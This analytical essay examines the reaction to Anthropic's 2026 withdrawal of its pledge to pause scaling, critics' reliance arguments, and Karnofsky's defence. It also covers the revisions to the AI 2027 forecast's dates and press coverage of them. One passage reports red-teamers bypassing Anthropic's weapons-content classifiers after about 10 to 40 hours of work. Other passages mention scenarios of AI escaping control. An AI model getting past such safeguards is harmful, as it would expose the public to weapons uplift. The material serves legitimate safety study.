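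### The right to amend and the request for specifics

The most direct objection to the reliance argument is that Anthropic had always reserved the right to change its policy. Anthropic's critics accept this. Mowshowitz writes that "technically they reserved the right to do it", and Habryka agrees that the policy's wording allowed revision. If the promise consisted only of that wording, Anthropic did not break it in February.

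The critics reply that Anthropic encouraged people to expect more than its wording guaranteed. Karnofsky (2026), an Anthropic employee who advocated the change, gives them some support. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he concedes that people could easily get the impression that Anthropic was committing itself in a way it could not undo, and he holds the company responsible for that.

People can also accept a right to amend a pledge without expecting every possible amendment. One critic argued that readers had expected Anthropic to adjust its safeguards as it learned more, but not to remove the if-then commitments altogether. According to Mowshowitz, Thomas accepts that the first version contained language suggesting a much higher bar for changing commitments than Anthropic eventually applied.

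Thomas said that early discussion of something like version 3 was widely accessible to Anthropic staff by January 2025, more than a year before the company published version 3. In between, the company released version 2.2, which still contained the pledge. Mowshowitz reports that the board approved the change only "very recently", so Anthropic had not necessarily decided in 2025. Even so, employees had good reason to doubt the pledge for a year while outsiders were still deciding whether to join or support the company.

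Karnofsky also asked for specifics about who promised what, and who made important plans because of it. He guessed that the claims of reliance had some truth in them, but was surprised by how little tangible detail he had seen. The critics have better evidence about the promises than about the plans, because Hubinger's comment, Habryka's account and Thomas's admission are all evidence of what Anthropic staff said.

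Critics have much less evidence of what people did because of the pledge. Ruben Bloom recalled that in 2022 people told him to worry less because Anthropic would not push the frontier, and that the safety policy later became the reassurance instead. But he did not describe any decision he made because of the pledge to pause. None of the people Mowshowitz quotes gives an example of someone taking a job, making an investment or abandoning a bill because of it. There is a strong case that Anthropic invited people to rely on the pledge, but how much this harmed them is uncertain.

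### How the press reported the change

News outlets mostly used words like "pledge" and "commitment" to describe the February revision. TIME reported that Anthropic was "dropping the central pledge of its flagship safety policy", and the Wall Street Journal's headline was "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments". Semafor wrote that the company had "dropped its pledge to pause", and Futurism wrote that the new policy dropped its "core safety commitment". The bluntest headline was PC Gamer's, "Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development". Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that he did not think the company was making "any kind of U-turn".

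Mowshowitz thought the Wall Street Journal's version left a lot out but was not wrong. Some coverage did make the old pledge sound stricter than it was. TIME and Futurism wrote that Anthropic had promised to stop unless it could "guarantee" adequate protection, whereas version 2.2 called for safeguards that would keep risks below acceptable levels. Readers who knew the pledge only from these articles would have thought Anthropic had broken a stricter promise than the one it made.

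### The November 2026 statements

Critics used the February change again in November, when Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time. On November 18, the day before trading began, a coalition of scientists, legal scholars and technology figures published the MisAnthropic Statement, which called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026) reported in *‘Not a safe AI company’* that the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, organised the statement. The nonprofit said in its launch press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), that it had "joined" the coalition. But six days later, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) wrote in the nonprofit's newsletter, *AISN #86*, that it had led the statement, which by then had more than 1,000 signatories.

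According to Constantin, the statement's signers accuse Anthropic of racing to build self-improving AI while warning that such AI could escape human control, and of using its safety branding to court investors, staff and the public. The complaint about the pledge comes instead from the Center for AI Safety's own press release, in which it accuses Anthropic of weakening its policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause, and of lobbying to weaken AI safety bills.

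The number of signatures doesn't show how many people think Anthropic broke its word. The signers include Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement that wants AI built as fast as possible and is unlikely to have relied on a promise to pause. Dan Hendrycks, the nonprofit's executive director, said that the members of the coalition "disagree on almost everything". Some of the press coverage concerned other promises. *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (Combs, 2026) reported the critics' charge that Anthropic had retreated on promises about regulation.

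*Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an "acrimonious split" between the company and the safety movement that helped create it. Such a split fits the reliance argument, since former allies are the people most likely to have relied on the pledge, but they had other grievances too. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine criticisms of Anthropic that the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin published in October. One concerned the abandoned commitment to pause, and others concerned the company's compute spending and a draft bill that would have overridden parts of state law. Amodei defended the policy change as necessary for flexibility and listed decisions that had cost the company money, including the delay of Mythos. Mowshowitz agreed that these decisions had been costly, though he thought that in several cases other considerations had left Anthropic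 little choice.

### Mowshowitz's undertaking and the November pause

In his April essay, Mowshowitz worried that Anthropic would use its rivals' behaviour as an excuse to go ahead almost regardless of the risk. He promised that if Anthropic ever paused for an extended period in a way that was "importantly costly", he would say publicly that he had been wrong, and he asked readers to remind him if he forgot.

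Anthropic's decision to delay pretraining from November to January is the first obvious test. Mowshowitz had not said how long an extended pause would have to be, so six weeks may or may not qualify. The delay's cost is also disputed. Nolan reported that Anthropic's shares jumped on the news, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to harm the company much. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post argued that the delay was only one of several costly measures, including the transfers of researchers to safety work.

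Mowshowitz (2026) responded to Amodei's announcement within two days, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He supports Amodei's position that federal law should not stop states from adopting stricter rules, but calls the safety standard Anthropic sets for the industry "woefully inadequate". He does not return to his undertaking in the opening sections, which cover Amodei's general argument and legislative proposals. A later section covers Anthropic's voluntary measures.

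If Mowshowitz did concede, he would be correcting a forecast about how Anthropic behaves. He could still say that the company broke its promise in February, because pausing by choice would not restore anyone's right to expect a pause.

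## The view that safety policies should change on their merits

Holden Karnofsky, who led the drafting of version 3.0, thinks people should judge an amendment by whether it improves the policy, without assuming in advance that the change is bad or that it is harmless. In his view, it should be hard to change a good policy for a bad reason, without making every change hard. People would then treat safety policies much as they treat forecasts, which they expect to change as evidence comes in.

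Karnofsky helped create these policies, working with METR (then called ARC Evals) in 2023 to develop the idea and promote it to companies. He began advising Anthropic about a year after it adopted its first policy, joined full time in January 2025, and started pushing for the new version the following month. He is married to Anthropic's president and disclosed in *We're Not Ready* (2023) that he had a financial interest in the company through her. His arguments would give the company more discretion, though his personal stake does not make them wrong.

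### The first policies as drafts

In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky writes that he always saw Anthropic's original policy as a "v1". Companies had no earlier example to copy, and he thinks the first version of most things is "pretty bad". He was frustrated that people came to treat the policy as a "sacred cow" and to see any less binding revision as dishonourable. If he had expected this, he would have pushed for a far less ambitious first version.

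If people blame a company for every loosened promise, it may keep rules it knows are bad. Karnofsky thinks this already happens to some extent, because people become afraid to make mistakes and to admit them. If readers punished every revision, forecasters would likewise publish vaguer forecasts and defend them for longer.

Karnofsky calls a rigid commitment a "double-edged sword". It makes it harder for a company to do the wrong thing later if the company has predicted its circumstances well, but harder to do the right thing if it has predicted them badly. A company should therefore bind itself less when it is less sure what it will face. Karnofsky says he now thinks good binding commitments are harder to write than he once believed.

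He does not want the public to accept every change without question, and he would like changes to be somewhat difficult to make, though less difficult than version 3.0, which took about a year. When asked what a commitment is worth if the company can revise it at any time, he replied that "at any time" hardly described such a long and difficult process. But much of that process took place inside Anthropic, so outsiders could not see how hard it was or what the objections were.

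### Three goals for a safety policy

Karnofsky says he had three goals for these policies in 2023. The first was to create a forcing function, something that pressures people to finish a task on time. If a company has said publicly that training a certain kind of model is unsafe without specific protections, its staff will try hard to have those protections ready. This works as long as the company would be embarrassed to miss its own standard.

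The second goal was to try out practices that governments could later require. Lawmakers find it easier to require a safeguard that several companies already use, or at least call important. The third was to build agreement about which abilities are dangerous, partly by connecting tests of AI models to specific threats. A company can advance both goals by using safeguards and publishing what it learns, even if it later changes its policy. Karnofsky therefore thinks none of the three goals required an ironclad promise. He adds that a large voluntary pause was never a core goal.

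METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), which introduced the idea, partly supports this account. METR described the policies as a testbed for regulation and expected voluntary commitments to be insufficient. But its five components of a good policy included a readiness to pause if protections could not keep up. METR also wrote that adopting a policy should ideally be a "strong and reliable signal" of how a developer would react to danger, which it can be only if the developer would really pause.

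Some other early supporters of these policies put more weight on pausing. For example, *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* estimated that a very good policy could cut the risk from AI perhaps tenfold, assuming that developers would either manage the danger or pause when their protections were clearly inadequate.

### Goals within reach and out of reach

Karnofsky's main evidence comes from watching Anthropic try to meet its own requirements. He thinks goals worked best when they were ambitious but achievable, just as a runner trying to beat a personal record over five kilometres will finish faster than one trying to beat the world record.

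Karnofsky's best example of success is resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules. Researchers prioritized building the ASL-3 classifiers, which block help with chemical and biological weapons, largely because of Anthropic's safety policy. Other teams then had to fit the classifiers into Anthropic's products, keep their running costs low, handle complaints about blocked requests, and make sure partner companies ran them too. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have managed this without a policy very much like this one, but he is unsure whether the result justified the effort.

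Habryka doubted the protection was worth much, and wrote that someone could jailbreak basically any model with about ten hours of work. Drake Thomas pointed out that Habryka's example involved a chemical weapon, which the announced protections did not cover at the time. A researcher involved in that example agreed, but said the team had later bypassed the biological filters too, with roughly 40 hours of work. The team reported the weakness and Anthropic fixed it. The policy had apparently led Anthropic to build a real defence, though a skilled team could still bypass it.

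The results for security were more mixed. Anthropic's staff disagreed about whether ASL-3 required protection against sophisticated employees who already had access to the model weights. Karnofsky thinks such protection was unrealistic in the time available, and that Anthropic probably met the easier standard, which didn't require it, even without some of its main new controls, such as a limit on how much data could leave the company's systems at once. He worries that the focus on such controls drew effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have made the company safer in general.

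People generally understood the next levels, ASL-4 and ASL-5, to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to be ready by then without pausing, possibly for years, or restricting the models so severely that the effect would be similar. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or improve security gradually and hope that the requirement would not apply soon. Their work no longer had the urgency of the work on ASL-3. Karnofsky also felt pressure to judge that models had not reached the thresholds.

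These examples are better evidence for setting achievable goals than for removing the pledge. Anthropic built its jailbreak defences while it was still promising not to deploy models without them. Karnofsky attributes most of the effect to everyone at the company knowing that its leaders had publicly backed the goal, but there was also the threat of a delay, and nobody can separate the two effects using this one case. Under version 3.0, a team that misses a Roadmap goal faces embarrassment, annoyed leaders and worse performance reviews. Karnofsky admits that this is a weaker incentive than a possible halt to training, and expects more realistic goals to make up for it.

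### Amending the policy early

Anthropic could have kept its pledge until it was about to break it, in case the difficult safeguards turned out to be possible. It might have reached that point soon. Karnofsky wanted to change the pledge sooner because he thought the old requirements were distorting the company's safety work every day. He also thought a last-minute change would encourage other companies to abandon their own commitments as soon as they became inconvenient.

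Another option was to publish the Roadmap and Risk Reports but leave the pledge in place. Karnofsky thought this would give staff two incompatible plans, one listing what they could achieve and the other listing whatever would make the risk very low. Anthropic would have had to tell staff to follow the first, leaving the second with little purpose.

Williams and Freund, who study AI governance, reach a similar conclusion. They compare three choices for Anthropic: keep the pledge and pause, keep it and rely on its escape clause when the time came, or drop it openly and add other measures. The first would mean falling behind, and the second would tempt the company to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. They prefer the third, although their first reaction to version 3.0 was rather negative.

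The timing supports Karnofsky's case. He had his reasons at least a year before the change, and Anthropic had not yet reached the point where the pledge would have forced it to stop. He says that the revision was mainly meant to correct design flaws, and that the poor prospects for regulation had been clear for some time. Anthropic's own explanation gave more weight to politics. Karnofsky says that both accounts are honest and that people had understood the policy's purpose differently from the start.

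### The case against pausing alone

METR recognised in 2023 that safety policies could backfire if cautious developers slowed down while incautious ones moved "forward as fast as they can". Karnofsky thinks a pause by Anthropic alone would probably backfire in this way.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by racing whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back, so a trustworthy agreement can help both. Karnofsky doubts that the AI race fits this description, because he believes at least some companies would not treat a rival's restraint as a warning. He thinks some companies close behind the leaders would see it as an opportunity, and might find it easier to raise money and recruit staff.

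A pause might still help if it alerted governments, but Karnofsky thinks a company that paused in what he calls the "grey zone" would look "deluded and over-alarmist", and that people might take its next warning less seriously. A company is in the grey zone when it cannot show that its model is safe but also cannot convince others that the model is dangerous. Anthropic's ambiguous biology results had left it there for more than nine months after it activated its ASL-3 protections.

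He also argues that the leader in a race can more credibly propose a draw, because rivals that do not expect to win are more likely to want a general slowdown. Some people outside Anthropic go further. Mowshowitz quotes the AI researcher davidad, who wrote that voluntary slowdowns made sense in 2024 as small steps towards an international agreement, but that by 2026 racing was the right move.

Williams and Freund accept that companies face a real collective problem, but they think a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the risks seriously, and could have prompted action on the wider problem. In their view, calling the risk unacceptable in a report while defending the decision to go ahead would not have the same effect. They add that companies that blame a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation.

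Another objection, from a commenter on Karnofsky's post, is that a careful developer stops being careful if it speeds up to match a reckless one. The case for staying in the lead therefore depends on Anthropic using that lead more safely than its rivals would.

Karnofsky does not rule out a unilateral pause. He has a private document describing when one might be right, but does not think he could turn it into a reliable rule, because so much depends on politics and on who would find the evidence convincing. Anthropic's six-week delay in November 2026 fits this approach, since no pledge required it, but it is only a weak test of his warnings about longer pauses.

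### METR's escape clause

METR addressed the problem of reckless rivals from the beginning. In its 2023 post, which Karnofsky helped frame and word, METR suggested that a developer could continue in some circumstances if it believed the risks from other developers were unacceptably high. The developer would first have to exhaust other ways of preventing those risks, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would also have to keep working with governments on immediate limits on all developers, including itself.

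The developer would then have to tell its employees, its board and the authorities that it was using the clause and that its own scaling was "no longer safe". It would have to say that the danger was immediate, and accept responsibility for going ahead. In METR's sample wording, which the Carnegie Endowment reproduced in 2024, the developer calls this "a dire situation" and promises to seek the US government's views.

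Anthropic's own exceptions became broader over time. According to Williams and Freund, the first version allowed looser restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Version 2's footnote about less careful rivals required no such emergency. Under both versions, Anthropic started from a high level of protection and needed a reason to lower it. Williams and Freund say version 3.0 reverses this for future safeguards: Anthropic now starts from a lower level and adds protection if its rivals do or if it has a clear lead.

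Karnofsky now thinks METR's clause was based on overestimates of how clearly tests would reveal danger and how willing governments would be to act. He expects that if Anthropic had used its escape clause in 2026, nobody would have been alarmed, and other companies would have learned that they could scrap their commitments without consequence. He may be right about the reaction, but METR's version would have forced a company to admit publicly that its work was unsafe, and that admission could have helped regulators even if the public ignored it. Version 3.0 has a milder requirement, that Anthropic explain its risks and compare itself with its competitors.

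### Karnofsky's earlier writing

When Karnofsky published his defence of version 3.0, some readers questioned whether he had always held these views. His earlier work supports much of what he says. In *We're Not Ready*, he wrote that when something is hard to design, his instinct is to hope that someone tries, learns from the shortcomings and tries again. He expected regulation to be necessary, and stricter than the rules companies would impose on themselves. He also wrote that people could first agree on the need to prepare for a pause and revise the conditions for it later.

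Karnofsky also wrote the Carnegie Endowment's 2024 introduction to if-then commitments, which warned that voluntary commitments would not stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities in the long run, and suggested his own escape clause. *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024), published that December, favoured releasing early versions of risk management policies and improving them. Habryka, who is otherwise harsh about Anthropic's conduct, said that Karnofsky had been clear and consistent with him.

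Other passages fit this view less well. The introduction defined an if-then commitment as including a promise to delay AI development if needed, and the definition itself made no exception for rivals. Karnofsky also wrote there that Anthropic "commits to pause AI deployment and development as needed". He repeated the definition, including the promise to delay, in another paper (Karnofsky, 2024) weeks before he joined Anthropic. In 2023 he had called broad agreement on conditional pauses "extremely valuable".

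Karnofsky replied that he had always expected these policies to work through regulation, and that he would have stressed voluntary pauses if he had been hoping for them. This is a fair reading of the 2023 essay. He has been consistent about revising policies and about the need for regulation, but he acknowledges that he has changed his mind about whether companies should write strict if-then commitments.

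His view of the best time to pause has also changed. In 2023 he wrote that the world would pause immediately if everyone shared his views. In hindsight, he thinks a global pause then would have been worse than one at the point implied by Anthropic's original policy, because researchers would have lost chances to learn. He had not promised anyone that he would keep his earlier view.

### Changing details and removing the structure

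Critics complain that Anthropic removed the if-then structure instead of adjusting its safeguards. This complaint carries weight because many supporters had seen that structure as the whole point of the policy. For example, *RSPs are pauses done right* describes companies committing to "stop scaling when particular capabilities benchmarks are hit" and resuming only once they meet safety targets. Someone who agreed with that description would have expected Anthropic to change the benchmarks or improve the targets, but still to stop scaling when a benchmark was hit.

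Karnofsky answered that other major projects he had worked on had changed almost beyond recognition, and that he would have predicted the same for safety policies. He said he would never have agreed that only the details would change. A commenter replied that a project can depart from its original vision without breaking any safety commitments.

When Anthropic announced its first policy, it gave some warning that the commitments might change, calling them its "current best guess" and predicting rapid iteration and course correction. But it also called them "an early iteration that we will build on", which suggests additions and repairs more than the removal of the central rule. Karnofsky's private expectations are evidence that he was sincere, but readers could rely only on what Anthropic had told them.

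### Freedom to do nothing

Karnofsky concedes that giving a company more freedom to do the right thing also makes it easier for the company to do very little. Nothing in version 3.0 forces Anthropic, or a company that copies it, to write a good Risk Report or an ambitious Roadmap. He hopes that companies with committed employees will produce good ones, and that outsiders will press other companies to match them.

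He adds that a strict policy would not have controlled an indifferent company either. Such a company would keep the promise while that was easy and drop it when it mattered. He thinks these policies have always depended on some people inside the company taking them seriously.

Publishing explanations can help those people. Anthropic wrote a report in 2025 on why it believed it met the ASL-3 standard. Since then, according to Karnofsky, employees discussing changes to the protections have often pointed out that the company would have to explain the changes in the next update. Having to explain changes discourages careless ones without forbidding any particular change, but it depends on readers who notice a poor explanation and are willing to object.

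Williams and Freund argue that Anthropic could have made firmer promises without returning to the old pledge. It could have guaranteed minimum staffing or spending for its Roadmap goals, or required the board's approval before deploying models above a certain level of ability. Anthropic controls its own budget and board procedures, so Karnofsky's objection to unachievable goals does not apply here. Such promises would have left the company free to change its methods while making it harder to neglect the work.

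Judging changes on their merits also requires information that outsiders often lack. They cannot inspect a company's security or unreleased models, and the company itself usually explains why a change is sensible. A mild presumption against weakening a policy protects outsiders because it requires the company to supply the evidence. Karnofsky's rule works better for people who can check the reasons themselves.

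### Conditions that readers could miss

Karnofsky's position is weakest on how Anthropic described its pledge. Habryka argued that if the company never meant to stop while others raced ahead, it could have said so, but that it instead presented the policy as unconditional. He imagined a website that promises never to share its users' private messages, dismisses anyone who doubts this, and then amends the promise and shares them all. The users would feel deceived even though the promise's terms allowed amendments.

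Karnofsky regrets the impression that the policy was unconditional. He says he supported goals that might be impossible because he assumed that companies would push back against unrealistic ones and that some would become achievable as technology improved. He already thought security against states was out of reach if powerful AI arrived very soon. He still thought it was worth first agreeing that the goal was desirable, and that companies could "figure something out" later if regulation had not arrived.

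This was a reasonable way to draft an experimental policy, but it was risky as a public promise. The people who wrote the safeguards could treat them as aspirations, while outsiders read that Anthropic would stop if it failed to meet them.

Mowshowitz argues that a clear condition would also have helped with coordination. A company that announces it will hold back only if its competitors do gives them more reason to join it than if they expect it to hold back anyway. Karnofsky is wary of firm promises of this kind, because Anthropic knows too little about its rivals and could commit itself to a burdensome step that nobody thought useful. Anthropic could also have explained that difficulty in 2023, so that people deciding whether to support the company would have known how much the pledge depended on its rivals.

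## How the AI 2027 forecast was revised and received

If people treat changed forecasts as routine, their reactions to the changes in *AI 2027* should show it. Few AI forecasts have a record as full as that of *AI 2027*, whose forecasters have published their dates, their reasons and some of their mistakes. In 2025 they moved the dates later, and in 2026 they moved them earlier, so the same people's revisions can be compared in both directions.

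### The scenario and its date

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a detailed story about the next few years of AI. The lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the story, AI systems take over coding at a leading company in early 2027, then AI research, and within about a year become superintelligent, meaning much better than the best humans at every cognitive task. In one of its two endings, AI kills almost everyone in 2030. The authors wrote that their goal was "predictive accuracy", but also that they were depicting one of many possible futures.

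Kokotajlo's median date was 2027 when he and his colleague Eli Lifland began drafting the scenario in early 2024, but it had moved to 2028 by the time they published it in April 2025. Astral Codex Ten's launch announcement, *Introducing AI 2027*, disclosed the change and explained that the team kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's most likely year, "and because it would be annoying to change". Lifland later said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of work.

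The most likely year for an event can fall well before the median year because AI progress could take decades longer than expected, but the event can't happen before today. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 10% chance of happening in 2026, 20% in 2027, 15% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is 2029, when the cumulative probability first passes 50%.

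### Two forecasters' dates from 2018 to January 2026

In AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, Lifland compiled his and Kokotajlo's past median forecasts for when artificial general intelligence (AGI) would arrive. The group defines AGI as AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The oldest entries are rough because Lifland inferred the first two from Kokotajlo's answers on a forecasting website, and the one for November 2020 refers to a "point of no return" instead of AGI.

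| When they gave the forecast | Kokotajlo's median for AGI | Lifland's median for AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | about 2070 | unknown |
| Early 2020 | about 2050 | unknown |
| November 2020 | 2030 | unknown |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| 2022 | 2029, then 2027 in December | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| Mid-2024 | 2027 | 2035 |
| December 2024 to January 2025 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
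| July to August 2025 | end of 2029 | 2033 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo moved his forecast from 2027 to 2028 in February 2025, mainly because of an argument by Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and automating real work. Lifland had started with much later dates and moved them earlier as models beat his expectations, first on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. In July 2025, he moved his dates later again, partly because he had corrected errors in the group's forecasting model.

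In December 2025 AI Futures Project replaced that model with its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later. A large part of the difference came from the group's new assumption that AI would speed up AI research less before it could do all the coding.

### Three milestones and three updates in 2026

The group's 2026 updates use three milestones. The first, an automated coder, exists when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The second, a superhuman AI researcher, exists when a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without AI. The third is AGI, as in the table above.

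| Milestone | January 2026 | April 2026 | August 2026 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated coder | Kokotajlo late 2029, Lifland early 2032 | Kokotajlo mid-2028, Lifland mid-2030 | Kokotajlo November 2027, Lifland January 2030 | – |
| Superhuman AI researcher | – | – | Kokotajlo 50% before 2029 | All authors: likely in 2027 |
| AGI | Kokotajlo December 2030, Lifland January 2035 | Both about 1.5 years sooner | – | 35–65% before 2028 |

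In April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) wrote in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had improved at coding faster than they expected. They relied on METR's time horizon, which is the length of the tasks AI can complete, measured by how long the tasks take humans. Kokotajlo now estimated that the time horizon was doubling every four months, rather than every five and a half. Because a new Anthropic model had impressed him, he also lowered his judgement of the time horizon an automated coder would need, from three years to one.

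The August update moved the dates less. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two methods of predicting when an automated coder will arrive, one based on AI companies' revenue and the other on "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. For the simplest uplift calculation, Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that the excess over 1 doubled every five months, and that an automated coder would correspond to an uplift of 20. The excess must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of May 2028. His overall median was earlier because the full model also includes AI's effect on the speed of AI research.

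Their uncertainty remained large. Lifland gave a 10% chance that an automated coder would arrive by June 2027 and a 10% chance that it would arrive after October 2070.

The August update also clarified that the dates assume AI companies go as fast as is technically possible. If governments or companies deliberately slow AI down, a late arrival will not count against the forecast. This condition works somewhat like an escape clause in a safety policy. It is reasonable, and arguably more informative than guessing how likely a slowdown is, but readers who see only the date may miss it. It also makes the August dates harder to compare with the earlier ones.

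### METR's estimate and the return to 2027

The largest change came in November, after METR studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on computing power, staffing, and released and unreleased models, and interviewing about 15 employees. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before.

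METR's main measure was Anthropic's version of an index that combines scores from many tests. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, the index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 a year afterwards. The new rate is 1.9 times the old one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other ways of analysing the tests gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9.

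The estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from other developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports two possible reasons METR gave for the gap. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' are.

METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably mattered in late 2025. Outsiders can check only part of this reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping its competitors. Much of that evidence was also ambiguous.

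Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, using METR's figures, that AI had sped up progress to about 1.7 times its old pace. Roughly, the pace had risen by 90% and AI accounted for 80% of that increase, which is about 70% of the old pace. If METR was right, they wrote, AI's speed-up of research was five months ahead of the *AI 2027* scenario. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model, Kokotajlo's, had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

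The authors then kept only the simulated futures where the speed-up had reached 1.7 by November 2026. In half of these, a superhuman AI researcher arrived by February 2027. The date moved later when the simulations also had to match a smaller speed-up in May. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and mid-2028. The authors judged arrival in 2027 "likely", provided nobody deliberately slowed AI down much.

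The AI 2027 forecasters treated the surprise as a sign of a fault in their model and looked for it, without reaching firm conclusions. In December 2025 they had moved their forecast later, largely because they expected AI to help less before full automation. METR's estimate suggests that this correction went too far.

METR's estimate is also relevant to a safety commitment. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR, who thought that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold its safety policy sets for dramatically accelerating AI research. The estimate is not enough to establish whether it had.

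### How people received the later dates

Most of the public criticism came when the dates moved later. In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that progress seemed somewhat slower than in the scenario, and gave his timeline as "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Sriram Krishnan, then a White House adviser on AI, objected that a forecast called "AI 2027" needed new branding if its authors now expected 2030, or at least a correction bigger than a footnote. On November 22 the authors added a note to the scenario's introduction saying that 2027 had been their most likely year and their median estimates had been somewhat later.

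News outlets covered the revision in January 2026, after the group published its new model. The Guardian's headline was "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity". Inc reported that an expert had predicted AI "Would End Humanity in 2027" and was now changing his timeline. He had not predicted this; even in the scenario's worse ending, humanity survives until 2030.

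The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* began by saying that Kokotajlo had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". The rest of the article was fairer. It mentioned that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had expected longer, and it quoted Kokotajlo's explanation. It also quoted Malcolm Murray, an AI risk expert, who said many other people had moved their timelines later in the past year. Nobody in the article accused Kokotajlo of dishonesty.

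The article also quoted Gary Marcus, a retired professor of neuroscience and frequent critic of AI companies, who had called the scenario a "work of fiction". Marcus was criticizing the scenario itself rather than the changes to its dates, so his remark gives little indication of how he judges revisions.

Several outlets made the revision look larger than it was. According to the AI Futures Project, they compared the old most likely year with a new median or with the new model's output. The Guardian, the Independent and the Daily Mirror also attributed the default dates on the model's website to Kokotajlo, although they came from Lifland's settings. The Irish Examiner's date of 2034 for superintelligence came from these defaults. A reader who compared 2027 with 2034 would have seen a seven-year delay, but Kokotajlo's own median for AGI had moved by about two and a half years since the scenario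 came out.

The authors were partly to blame, and admitted that they had not reported their old medians or their new most likely year very prominently. The website did show whose settings it was using, but they changed the default to Kokotajlo's after the articles appeared. Even people who followed the subject closely made mistakes. In a forum discussion, *It looks like AI 2027 was posted on April 3rd, 2025?*, a commenter trying to grade the scenario wrote that it was faster than the authors' most likely case. One of the authors replied that the scenario was faster than their median but close to what most of them had thought most likely.

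### How people received the return to 2027

When the dates moved earlier again in November 2026, the coverage emphasized the danger, whereas January's headlines had been about an expert who moved his date. The headline of Croxton's (2026) Defense One article followed an admission of error, *"I was seriously wrong"*, with a warning, "Experts say superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as next year". *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, 2026) covered METR's estimate as news about Anthropic.

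This contrast is limited evidence for two reasons. First, METR had just published new evidence from inside a leading company, while the January revision came mainly from a rebuilt model, which is harder to report as news about the world. Second, some coverage did not fit the contrast. 凤凰网 ran a headline that translates as "Former OpenAI researcher changes his tune", much as outlets had in January, although it explained METR's figures carefully in the article and pointed out that the 80% was a guess.

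Commentators were more critical than the headlines. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed that the dates should move earlier but put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%. He worried that some people were overreacting, and complained that many of the new updates looked like "people fixing their failure to update previously", since AI companies had been saying for months that their research was speeding up. Some well-informed people had still expected a much smaller speed-up. Ryan Greenblatt, who researches AI timelines, had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

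Mowshowitz added that past predictive failures "are not what is important" and that the focus should be on what would happen next. He had been much less forgiving of Anthropic in April, when he argued that even a good reason for dropping its pledge did not excuse the company from the consequences. He criticised both revisions but wanted a lasting penalty only for the broken commitment. The cases also differ because Anthropic gained freedom from its revision, whereas the forecasters gained little from admitting that their model had failed.

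Other forecasters disagreed. Patel hosted a discussion between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, another AI forecaster (*AI researchers debate what we should do next*, 2026). They were asked for the chance that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. They agreed that this was not a huge difference and that society needed a plan either way.

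### Whether a dated title resembles a promise

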